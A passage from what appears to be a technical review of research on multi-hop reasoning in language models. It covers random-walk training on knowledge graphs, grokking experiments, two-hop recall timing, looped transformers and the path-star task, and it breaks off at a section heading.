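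The model's output was generally closer to the weighted sum than to the unweighted one. In Countries, a graph with 227 entities and two relations, every test answer lies three steps from the starting country. The divergence between the model's output and the weighted sum fell suddenly once the sum included three-step rules. Adding longer rules moved the unweighted sum further from the model's output, probably because a walk across many borders can end on the wrong continent. The weighted sum gives such rules little weight, and the model apparently learned to discount them too.

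On UMLS, a biomedical graph with 135 entities and 49 relations, the model answered more accurately than either sum. Wang and colleagues suspect it learned weights that depend on both the starting entity and the relation. The model would then be computing a better version of the sum, but it could instead be doing a different computation.

A close match between output distributions doesn't show which it is. Wang and colleagues prove that the divergence between the answers is never larger than the divergence between the weights that the two methods give to the rules. Similar weights therefore guarantee similar answers, but very different weights can also produce similar answers. In the toy graph, the rule through Spain alone and the rule through Spain and France both lead to Europe, so a model could rely on either and give the same answer. They also assume that the model's output is a mixture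 over rules, which is the point in dispute. A model might instead use no rules, storing each country as a point in a space where neighbours lie close together and answering with the region of the nearest points.

Researchers could test this more directly by deleting Spain's edge to Europe from the training data and checking whether the answer for Portugal changes by as much as the sum predicts. They could also change the network's internal activity and observe the effect. Wang and colleagues did neither, and they call their account "one (of many) valid ways" to explain the behaviour.

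### The length of the walks

Wang and colleagues varied the maximum length of the training walks from 1 to 20 steps on all five graphs. A one-step walk is a single triple, so at a maximum length of 1 the model is not trained on any multi-step paths. Accuracy generally rose sharply between lengths 1 and 5, and on most graphs it peaked at some length and then fell slightly. They think it fell because long walks contain too many unrelated triples.

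On Countries, models trained on walks of fewer than three steps still answered some of the three-step questions. No single walk contained a whole path from question to answer, so the models must have combined pieces of different walks. This goes beyond adding up paths seen in training, at least if we take that phrase literally. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) studies the extreme case, in which models are trained only on single triples. It tests them on missing triples that follow from rules latent in the graph, and relates the model size they need to the complexity of the data.

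### Walks through written solutions

Wang and colleagues built a graph from written solutions to maths problems, which don't come with one. For each step of a solution, they ran a language model on the question and all the steps so far, and averaged the activity of its last layer into one list of numbers. They then sorted these lists into 100 groups using K-means, a standard clustering method. Each group is a node meant to represent a state of reasoning, and the links between nodes come from the original solutions.

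A walk follows one solution for a few steps and then jumps to another solution that passes through the same node. For example, it might begin with "Ben collected 36/3=12 shells" and "Alan collected 12\*4=48 shells". The last step belongs to a group of multiplications, so the walk could continue from "Alice sold 60\*2=120 oranges". The result is not a valid solution to any problem, but it keeps the common pattern of computing a base quantity and then multiplying it.

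The researchers trained small models on these walks for 500 steps and then on the original solutions for 2,000 steps. For comparison, they trained the same models on the original solutions for all 2,500 steps. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved without and with training on the walks.

| Model | GSM8K | AQUA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 24.8 → 26.1 | 31.4 → 33.9 | 56.4 → 60.3 |
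| Yi 6B | 32.2 → 33.1 | 37.0 → 39.8 | 65.8 → 67.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 26.8 → 28.5 | 30.0 → 34.6 | 53.3 → 55.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 37.1 → 41.2 | 35.0 → 37.4 | 66.4 → 69.0 |

Every score improved, by 0.9 to 4.6 points, but the gains depend on the settings. After training on the walks for 1,000 steps instead of 500, Llama 2 7B's average over the three sets was slightly lower than without the walks. With 200 groups instead of 100, the gain disappeared. The main results use the best value of each setting, which may make the method look more reliable than it is.

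The best walk length was 10 steps for GSM8K and AQUA, whose solutions average about four to five steps, and 5 steps for SVAMP, whose solutions average 1.4. Walks of several steps always beat one-step walks, so the order of the steps seems to matter. But recombined solutions might help only because they add variety to a small training set. The experiment supports training on such walks, but it is weaker evidence about how models reason than the knowledge-graph results are.

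### The locality account

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, had already offered a different explanation of multi-step reasoning, which concerns what appears together in the training data. Their example is the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages connect France directly to the climate of Paris. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use two associations it has seen often in place of one it has hardly seen. In symbols, if $A$ influences $C$ only through $B$,

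$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\, P(B \mid A)$$

and a model can know both factors on the right well without ever having seen $A$ and $C$ together.

They prove a version of this for a chain of variables in which the training data shows only adjacent pairs. The training objective rewards matching the data and also pulls every prediction towards a uniform guess. Two variables that never appear together have no data to match, so the direct prediction of one from the other is uniform. Predictions for adjacent variables lie between the truth and a uniform guess. Chaining them gives an estimate that also lies between the two, and is therefore closer to the truth than the direct prediction.

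The researchers generated 100 random Bayes nets, graphs whose edges show which variables directly influence which, with 100 yes-or-no variables in each. In every net they set aside 25 pairs of variables that strongly predicted each other despite having no edge between them, and they kept the ten nets in which these pairs were most closely related. They then trained a small transformer on a million samples from each. A sample showed only the variables near a central one, and never both variables in a set-aside pair. After training, they asked the model for the probability of one variable in a pair given the other, either directly or after it had generated values for intermediate variables.

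Generating intermediate variables made the estimates substantially more accurate, but only if the samples followed the neighbourhoods of the net. It gave little benefit when the samples included nearly all the variables at once. When the researchers took the neighbourhoods from a different net, the model failed to learn the individual links, so it couldn't chain them together reliably. Its estimates then tended to reflect how common each value was overall. The theorem doesn't explain this, since it predicts a uniform guess.

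Local data also required less training. A model trained on nearly complete samples, which included the test pairs, needed over three times as much training before its direct predictions were as good as the local model's predictions with intermediate steps.

Wang and colleagues consider Boolean variables too simple a stand-in for real reasoning, but they accept that their own hypothesis implies a similar local structure. Prystawski and colleagues find that direct prediction fails for held-out pairs, which never appear together in a training sample. Wang and colleagues' models, however, complete missing triples without writing any intermediate steps. The training data explains most of this difference. In Wang and colleagues' data, a walk from Portugal through Spain to Europe puts Portugal and Europe in the same paragraph, even though the edge between them is missing.

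The effect of walk length fits both accounts. Single triples keep the ends of a path apart, while very long walks put almost any two entities together, which destroys the local structure. Wang and colleagues offer this loss of local structure as another explanation for the decline at long lengths. The curve therefore does not distinguish between the accounts, and both may be right.

### The shape of written reasoning

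*Topology of Reasoning* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) measured reasoning with the clustering method that Wang and colleagues had used to generate training data. It treated each line of a model's output as a step, averaged the network's activity over the line, and sorted all the lines into 200 clusters. A solution is then a path through the clusters. Some clusters correspond to operations such as addition, and one contains lines that begin with "Wait", where the model reconsiders an earlier step.

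They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of its R1 model. The reasoning model's paths returned to earlier clusters more often, about five times per problem. Its graphs also had more tightly connected local groups and a larger diameter, which is the greatest shortest-path distance between any two connected clusters. They suggest that returning to earlier states and exploring widely both improve reasoning.

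Solution length could explain much of this pattern. If lines fell into the 200 clusters at random, a ten-line solution would return to an earlier cluster about 17% of the time, and a sixty-line solution almost always would. Reasoning models write much longer solutions, and the paper's main comparisons don't correct for length. Some cycles are also clearly useless. The 14-billion-parameter model's solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, all contained cycles, partly because the model kept switching between languages, but it solved fewer problems than the 32-billion-parameter model.

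Minegishi and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on two versions of a set of 1,000 worked solutions. The version known to give better results (56.7% against 50.0% on AIME 2024) also produced larger diameters. They propose using the diameter to help choose training data, but two versions of one dataset are weak evidence for that.

### Training on paths from a medical graph

A knowledge graph can also supply training problems for a model that has already learned from ordinary text. Dedhia, Kansal and Jha (2025), in *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence*, sampled random paths of one to three hops from a large medical graph. A language model turned each path into a multiple-choice question about a patient, and a stronger model, given the path, wrote out the reasoning. The researchers kept only the items that both the question-writing model and one other model judged correct. They fine-tuned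 QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on the resulting 24,000 problems.

With 8,000 training problems in each case, three-hop paths gave clearly better results than single hops, and a mixture of lengths did better still. On the hardest questions, however, three-hop paths alone beat the mixture.

The tuned model, QwQ-Med-3, outscored other open models by 10 to 20% on ICD-Bench, a test of 3,675 questions. But the same procedure generated both ICD-Bench and the training problems from the same graph. The researchers excluded training problems whose paths exactly matched those of test questions, but allowed partial overlap. The benefit nearly disappeared on independent medical tests. QwQ-Med-3 scored 85.4% on MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams, compared with 87.1% for the original model. It gained between 0.2 and 1.6 points on three other tests.

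In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on most of a similar set of problems, then used the remaining 5,000 for reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers and for mentioning the entities on the path. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on ICD-Bench from 76.0% with fine-tuning alone to 83.6%. Accuracy rose by 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 points on five-hop questions, although the training paths had at most three hops.

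The reward is easier to exploit than the one in Search-on-Graph-R1. A correct answer gets 0.1 points and a wrong one loses 1 point, while naming every entity on the path adds 1.5. Before any penalty for repetition, a wrong answer that names every entity scores 0.5, more than the 0.1 for a correct answer that names none. The model still became more accurate, so this weakness evidently didn't ruin the training.

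The results by hop count are harder to interpret. The model did best on the five-hop questions, answering 89.3% correctly, but we would expect accuracy to fall with more hops if each were a further inference that could go wrong. A longer path may put more clues into the question. The questions also don't always follow their paths. In one example from Dedhia and colleagues' paper, the path ends at nitric oxide as the treatment, but nitric oxide isn't an option, and the correct answer is another drug, sildenafil.

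The method needs a reliable graph, which most fields lack. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues that language models are too unreliable to extract such graphs from specialist text and recommends a dedicated system, GraphMERT. *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* (2026) reports that generating problems from legal contracts yielded 4.4 times as many usable examples when paths were first chosen by graph search. The trained model's improvement tracked the number of examples, not the quality of each chain of facts.

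Training on fictional problems provides better evidence that models can learn to combine facts. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin et al., 2026) used simple rules to generate multi-hop problems about fictional worlds and trained models on them by reinforcement learning. The models then scored significantly higher on established question-answering tests about the real world. Because the training problems contained no real facts to memorise, the improvement must have come from practice in combining facts or from some more general effect of the training.

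## Two-step questions answered from memory

Combining facts requires a path of at least two edges. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas, the bridge entity, and then from Texas to Austin. In most of the experiments below, both facts are in the model's weights and the model has to answer immediately, without writing "Texas" first.

Models that can state each fact separately often fail to combine them. Researchers call this the compositionality gap. One possible reason is the order of the layers. Suppose only layers 10 to 15 of a 32-layer network can supply the capital of Texas. If the network identifies Texas by layer 8, it can look up the capital. If it identifies Texas at layer 20, the layers with the second fact have already run. Writing "Texas" down avoids the problem, because the written word enters the next pass at the first layer.

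A model may answer a two-step question correctly without taking both steps. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" may have appeared together so often in training that a model answers correctly without recalling the year. The researchers therefore exclude questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

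### From Dallas to Austin

Researchers can rule out such a shortcut by changing the bridge entity inside the network. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) does this for the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers found internal activity representing that Dallas is in Texas, which fed into activity representing that Austin is the capital of Texas. When they replaced the Texas activity with the corresponding activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The swap would not have changed the answer if the model had relied on a memorised link from Dallas straight to Austin.

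This is good evidence for one question in one model. The method captures only a fraction of the network's computation, and Anthropic warns that some of the mechanisms it finds may be artefacts of the tools.

*MicroLens* (2026) tested Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model with 34 layers, on questions of the same form. Asked for the capital of the country containing a given city, Gemma answered 30 of 51 questions correctly. Most of its wrong answers named the country, the intermediate step on the path, instead of the capital. It answered "Switzerland" for Zurich and, in a version about American states, "Florida" for Tampa.

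The study also found that a bridge entity can be readable inside the network without affecting the answer. By layer 25, the position of the question's last word held a copy of the state. Replacing that copy with one of a different state left the answer "Austin" unchanged, so the model was no longer using it.

### Recall that comes too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the timing problem in six open models. They generated 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". For each model, they discarded questions it could answer with a part missing, because those questions didn't test two-step recall. For example, they discarded the question above if the model replied "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite knowing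 both facts.

They used a method called Patchscopes to find where the bridge entity first appears. It copies the model's activity at one position and layer into a second prompt, which is designed to make the model describe whatever that activity represents. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the activity encoded John Lennon. The table shows the average layer at which each entity first became readable. The bridge was read at the end of "the performer of Imagine" and the answer at the end of the question.

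| Model | Layers | Bridge, correct answers | Bridge, wrong answers | Final answer, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge appeared before the answer, as two-step recall requires. The evidence that late recall causes the errors is weaker. In four models, the bridge appeared later for wrong answers, though in one of them by only 0.2 layers. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier.

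An intervention called back-patching gives better evidence. Biran and colleagues copied the activity from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, then let the network continue from there. This gives a bridge entity recalled too late another pass through the layers that may hold the second fact. In up to 66% of the cases a model had got wrong, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

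That figure is an upper limit, since it counts a question as repaired if any pair of layers works. A 32-layer network has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and nobody knows in advance which pair to use. Still, the repair required no new facts, so many of these failures must come from how the network uses the facts it has stored.

On longer paths, the bridge entity may not appear before the answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied Patchscopes to questions of up to four hops. They found the usual order on two-hop questions. But on four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer was readable at layer 4.2 on average and the first bridge entity only at layer 5.6. They propose that early layers recall many related entities at once and later layers select among them.

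This rules out a strict sequence in which each entity becomes readable only after the one before it. It doesn't show that the model skips the intermediate steps, because an entity closely associated with the subject could be readable early without contributing to the answer. Liu and colleagues note that Patchscopes output from shallow layers is noisy, although the inversion persisted when they filtered that output.

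### Training far past memorisation

With commercial models, researchers can't check which facts appeared together in training. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, therefore made up all the facts and trained transformers on them from scratch. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who studied random walks.)

Their knowledge graph had 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 outgoing edges, each with a different relation and leading to a random entity. They call the resulting 40,000 single facts atomic facts, and the two-hop facts that follow from them inferred facts. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together imply that Barack's wife was born in 1964. The model received three tokens, the starting entity $h$ and the two relations $r_1$ and $r_2$, and had to predict the entity at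 the end of the path.

The researchers set aside 5% of the atomic facts, or 2,000. The model saw these facts on their own during training but never as part of a two-hop example. It also trained on the other 38,000 atomic facts and on a random selection of the two-hop facts that follow from them. The first test used the rest of those two-hop facts. The second test, the out-of-distribution test, used two-hop facts built entirely from the 2,000.

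An eight-layer transformer reached over 99% accuracy on its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point it had never scored above 9.2% on the first test, so it had mostly memorised the examples. The researchers kept training it, and after around 50 times as many steps, its accuracy on the first test was almost perfect. Generalisation that comes long after a model has fitted its training data is known as grokking. Accuracy on the second test stayed at zero, even after 2 million steps.

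How quickly the model generalised depended on the ratio

$$\phi = \frac{\text{inferred facts in training}}{\text{atomic facts available for two-hop examples}}$$

The run above used $\phi = 7.2$, or about 274,000 two-hop examples. The model generalised faster at higher ratios, and at $\phi = 18$ it reached 96.7% on the first test before it had finished fitting the training data. Since each of the 38,000 facts has only about 19 usable continuations, a ratio of 18 means training included roughly 95% of all possible two-hop facts. Changing the number of entities at a fixed ratio made no qualitative difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the mix of training data matters more than the amount, contrary to earlier explanations of grokking.

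### The circuit and its missing facts

To find out what had changed during the long training, the researchers ran the network on two questions that differed by one token and had different answers. They copied one piece of internal activity from the second run into the first and checked whether the prediction changed. They also used the logit lens, which converts the activity at each layer directly into token probabilities, to see which entities that activity represented.

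These methods revealed a two-stage circuit. The first five layers look up the first fact and place the bridge entity at the position of $r_1$, while the position of $r_2$ retains the second relation. The last three layers use the bridge entity and the second relation to look up the second fact.

The bridge entity was already readable at layer 5 when grokking began, but changing it had little effect on the answer. This effect grew during the long training, which means the network had learned the first hop early and learned the second hop later.

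Wang and colleagues explain the change by the number of facts each solution must store. At $\phi = 9$, memorising everything requires storing about 380,000 facts. The two-stage circuit needs one copy of the atomic facts in the lower layers and at most one more in the upper layers, for a total of at most 80,000. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours efficient solutions, and increasing it sped up grokking. Counting facts is only a rough measure of efficiency, since a network can also memorise a graph in a geometric form that reflects its overall shape.

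The same account explains the failure on the second test. A fact gets a copy in the upper layers only if some training example uses it as a second hop. The network had learned the 2,000 reserved facts, but they never appeared in that role, so nothing in training pushed the network to store them there. It still found the right bridge entity for these questions, but on this explanation the upper layers had no copy of the second fact to look up.

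### Why comparison succeeds

A second task gave the opposite result. The researchers assigned 1,000 entities random values for 20 attributes, such as age, and trained a model to say whether one entity's value was lower than, equal to or higher than another's. They again withheld some facts (10%) from every training comparison. After grokking, the model also compared entities correctly using the withheld facts.

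Composition and comparison both combine two facts, but their graphs differ. Composition is a path, in which the second lookup can't begin until the first has produced the bridge entity. Comparison has two independent inputs. The lower layers look up both values at the same time, and the upper layers compare them. Each fact therefore needs to be stored only once, and the lower layers hold the withheld facts just like the others.

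Wang and colleagues made the comparison task harder by removing the attribute values of the withheld entities. The small transformer had to infer where these entities ranked from their comparisons with others. It scored 99.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the relevant facts in the prompt, scored at most 37.3%. That contrast is dated, and it was uneven because the small transformer had trained at length on exactly these facts.

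### Putting facts where the second hop needs them

Both hops in the composition test used withheld facts, so the test doesn't show whether one new hop is enough to cause failure. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested new first hops and new second hops separately. In both studies, models eventually handled a first hop that had never appeared in a two-hop example, but they never handled a new second hop.

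Zhang and colleagues give another reason why training on single facts doesn't help the upper layers. When the model completes a single fact, the lower layers have already found the answer, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. They checked this by predicting the final layer's activity from layer 5 with a linear formula, which worked almost perfectly for single facts and much less well for two-hop questions. When they trained only the upper layers to look up the withheld facts from internal representations, performance on new second hops improved substantially.

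Wang and colleagues blame the transformer's design, which prevents the upper layers from using facts stored in the lower ones. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, show that changing the training data can be enough to overcome this. They repeated every atomic fact with a placeholder token added, so that its relation took the position of the second relation in a two-hop question. They added no two-hop examples with the withheld facts. On a smaller graph of 200 entities, a standard transformer then answered all the withheld two-hop questions correctly.

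Even with padding, the model failed when only the withheld facts appeared in the padded format, or when training included no two-hop examples. Venuto and Venuto hypothesize that the ordinary facts connect the padded format to the two-hop rule, so that the rule carries over to the withheld facts. It is also unclear how to pad facts in ordinary text, where a second hop has no fixed position.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, used text closer to ordinary writing, in the form of biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had a friend, an enemy, and attributes such as a birthday and a university. GPT-2 models trained on these biographies answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly but only about 1% of two-step questions, such as when someone's friend was born.

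The researchers then added two-hop statements about one group of people to the pretraining data, trying nine combinations of formats. They fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of this group and tested it on the rest. The best combination raised two-hop accuracy on these people to 76%. For people who had appeared only in plain biographies, accuracy stayed at 1 to 2% with all nine combinations.

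Training only on statements that named the bridge entity gave an accuracy of 2%. Training on statements that left it out gave 54% when they were written as ordinary sentences and 71% when they were written as triples. Examples with the intermediate step written out therefore did not teach the model to do that step without writing it.

Karmim and colleagues say this kind of reasoning requires exposure in pretraining. Their results support that for a standard transformer and the formats they tried, but the padded facts and looped transformers are counterexamples to the general claim.

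### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the same layers more than once, so a fact stored in them is available on every pass. The first pass can find the bridge entity and the second can look up the answer, without another copy of the facts. Wang and colleagues tested a version in which the first four layers and the last four shared their weights. It learned to answer questions built from the withheld facts, although much more slowly than the others. Zhang and colleagues found that the same kind of sharing worked for both new first hops and new second hops.

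Both experiments trained the model to predict only the answer, which is common practice in this research, whereas ordinary language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested whether this difference matters. They trained on the atomic facts of two separate graphs of 500 entities each, but took all the two-hop examples from the first graph. They then tested on two-hop questions about the second.

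A plain looped transformer answered at most 1.2% of these questions, even when trained only on answers. Its training data included two or four two-hop examples per atomic fact, compared with 12.6 in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Zhang and Chen attribute the failure to the form in which the bridge entity reaches the second pass. In a single fact, an entity enters the network as a token embedding, the list of numbers that represents that token. After the first pass of a two-hop question, the bridge entity is present only in the network's internal activity, in a different form.

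Their architecture, Baton, converts the bridge back into an embedding between the passes. If $q(v)$ is the probability that the network gives to token $v$ after the first pass, and $W_v$ is the embedding of that token, the second pass receives

$$\sum_v q(v)\,W_v$$

When the network assigns a high probability to Texas as the bridge, this sum is close to the ordinary embedding of "Texas". The second pass can then process the rest of the question as a single-fact question about Texas. With answer-only training, two of Baton's three variants answered 98 to 100% of the test questions correctly at their best and stayed near that level. When the researchers passed on the internal activity without converting it, accuracy fell to 3% or less, although the network still identified the right bridge for at least 99.9% of the questions.

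Training on every token undid much of this success. One of the two successful variants failed completely, because the position where it had to form the bridge entity was now also trained to predict the next word of the question. In "Ann's mother's birthplace", for example, the model had to predict "birthplace" after "Ann's mother's", and the mother's name never appears. The other variant forms the bridge in a separate stream that doesn't have to predict a word. Its accuracy rose to an average peak of 78% but fell to 49% by the end of training, with final scores between 14% and 86% across six runs.

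During the decline, the network still answered every single-fact question about the second graph correctly and nearly always found the right bridge, so the errors were mostly in the second hop. The researchers suspected random variation in which words followed which in the training sentences, but the decline persisted when they removed that variation by training on exact probabilities. It disappeared when they also trained the network to predict only the answer in two-hop sentences. They don't know how predicting the other words damages the second hop, and they tested only tiny models, with about 3.4 million parameters, on one sentence template. But since ordinary language models train on every word, success in answer-only experiments may not carry over to them.

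### Scores of larger models

Ordinary, fairly large-scale pretraining doesn't reliably produce the skill. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of web text. The two-hop test put the facts in the prompt. Three sentences gave people's birth years, and three more each linked another person to one of those people by a shared year. For example, the prompt might say that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, and the model had to give Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text came in between. All the other models were near chance.

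A missing copy of a fact in the upper layers can't explain this result, because the models never had to recall the birth years from their weights. The models had also received no training after pretraining. Allen-Zhu expects that larger models may learn the skill, and recommends including simple reasoning examples early in pretraining.

Frontier models do considerably better. Greenblatt (2026) tested them on facts they already knew in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*. One question asked who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The pairings are arbitrary, so a model is unlikely to have seen the first entity and the answer together. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and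 7%, and GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% and 3.9%. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

Missing knowledge explains little of the shortfall. Claude Opus 4.5, which did worse than Opus 4 on this test, answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning. Gemini's scores are less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt started the model's answer for it and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt puts the chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated the scores at a bit under 10%. The tests date from January 2026, so the strongest models of late 2026 may score higher.

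Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 scored best when the prompt followed the question with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300. Without it, Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%, and Opus 4's to 17% and 5%. Filler gives the network more positions to compute at but no more layers, since information at every position still passes through the same layers once. Late recall therefore can't fully explain the failures, unless the extra positions help the network find the bridge sooner.

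The contrast between paths and parallel lookups also appears in two-step questions. Asked to add two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time and Opus 4.5 86%. When the models had to name the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, the scores dropped to 36% and 7%. A model can look up the two numbers in parallel, but it needs their sum before it can look up the element.

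These scores are compatible with the failures of small models, because Greenblatt's questions resemble the ones about exposed people, on which GPT-2 reached 76%. Both combine familiar entities in new ways. Elements, years and prize winners appear in a wide range of contexts in web text, probably including many in which they serve as an unstated bridge, so Greenblatt's questions don't test facts that a model has met only in isolation.

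In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned larger models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a natural one. The two-stage circuit predicts the second result when the invented fact comes first, because the natural fact then supplies the second hop.

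Model size matters as well as exposure. Greenblatt also put lookup tables for every hop in Opus 4.5's prompt, which removes the need for recall, much as in Allen-Zhu's test. When the prompt repeated the problem and tables, Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Teaching a model this strong two invented facts would help separate the effects of size and exposure. If it still couldn't combine them without writing out the intermediate step, the limit would come from how models store new facts, and increasing model size alone wouldn't remove it.

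## The path-star task, where next-token training fails

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the path-star task to make finding a path as simple as possible, with the whole graph given in the prompt. The networks they trained on it still did no better than guessing, even after 200,000 examples. Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing, the standard training method. Other researchers have since used teacher forcing to train networks to do the task by changing the data, so the dispute is now about what exactly goes wrong.

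### One choice at the centre

A path-star graph has one central node and separate arms of equal length that extend from it without branching. The prompt lists all the edges in random order, then gives the centre and the node at the end of one arm. The model has to write that arm from the centre outward.

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three arms: 4→8→2→7, 4→9→1→3 and 4→5→10→6. The model sees only a shuffled list of edges, such as:

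2→7, 4→5, 1→3, 10→6, 4→8, 9→1, 5→10, 8→2, 4→9

If the goal is node 7, the answer is "4, 8, 2, 7". The only choice is the first step from the centre, node 4, where edges lead to 8, 9 and 5. Each arm is three steps long, so the lookahead is 3.

Read backward, the problem involves no choice at all. Only one edge leads into 7, and it comes from 2. Only one leads into 2, from 8, and only one leads into 8, from the centre. A model that traces these edges internally can then write the path forward. It can't memorise the answer, because every graph has new random labels. (A model that has stored one fixed graph in its weights faces a different problem.)

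### The Clever Hans cheat

Under teacher forcing, the model is given the correct earlier nodes, so it has to predict 2 from "4, 8". It can find the edge that starts at 8 and copy the node at the other end, without considering the goal. It can predict every later node the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but stopped tapping its hoof when it noticed its trainer's involuntary cues. More data can't fix the problem, because the cheat gives the right answer on every training example.

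The cheat doesn't work for the first node after the centre, because several edges start at the centre. The model has to find that node from the prompt alone. In principle, training on the later nodes could help it learn to do this, since each one is an intermediate result of the backward trace. For example, learning to get from 7 to 2 is a step towards getting from 7 to 8. But once the model predicts the later nodes by copying, training on them no longer teaches it the trace.

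Learning the first node alone amounts to a search through possible procedures. Suppose a procedure has $l$ steps, and each step could be any of $|C|$ simple operations, such as finding a node in the edge list and copying the token a certain number of places before it. There are then

$$|C|^l$$

possible procedures. With ten operations and five steps, that is 100,000. One wrong step leads to an unrelated node, so a procedure with four correct steps out of five does no better than one with none. Training gets no sign that it is getting closer. Under assumptions of this kind, Bachmann and Nagarajan show that the time needed to learn the first node grows exponentially with the length of the path.

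Those assumptions may not hold for real networks. Every step of the backward trace is the same lookup, so a network biased toward repeating one operation would have to search only $|C|$ possibilities. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge this, and add that very short arms or relevant pretraining could also make the search feasible.

### The experiments

The researchers trained three networks: a 12-layer transformer from scratch, the pretrained 36-layer transformer GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which replaces attention with a running state. Within each experiment, all training and test graphs had the same number and length of arms, with labels drawn from a pool of 100. They trained the networks until they fitted the 200,000 examples perfectly, and kept training the smaller ones for up to 500 passes in case they generalised late.

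All three networks scored close to $1/d$ on new graphs with $d$ arms. With five arms, they scored 19.1%, 19.4% and 20.2%. The table gives the percentage of answers GPT-2 Large got right under four kinds of training. The arm lengths include the centre.

| Arms × length | Guessing | Ordinary training | First node only | Reversed path | Teacherless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 50 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
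| 2 × 20 | 50 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 × 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 × 5 | 10 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 × 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

To check for the cheat, the researchers gave the ordinarily trained networks the first node of a randomly chosen arm. The networks followed that arm to its end more than 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal, except on graphs with 20 arms, which they struggled to learn at all. Given the correct first node, the 12-layer transformer completed arms of 40 nodes with few mistakes. The failure therefore doesn't come from small errors accumulating over a long answer.

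Training on the first node alone also failed. A one-node answer has no earlier nodes for teacher forcing to reveal, so the first node is hard even without teacher forcing or the cheat. The cheat only stops the model from learning things from the other nodes that could have helped it with the first.

Reversing the path makes the task easy because the model can then find each node from the previous one with a single lookup. In effect, it writes out the backward trace as a chain of thought.

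Teacherless training gives the best evidence that the lost supervision matters. It replaces the revealed nodes with a repeated dummy token, so the network has to predict the whole path from the prompt. Trained this way, GPT-2 Large learned four of the six graphs tested, including the first node. On the five-arm graph, it learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, which suggests that it worked backward from the goal. But models trained this way often failed to fit even the training data. The 12-layer transformer learned only the smallest graph, and Mamba learned none.

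### Learning the task with teacher forcing

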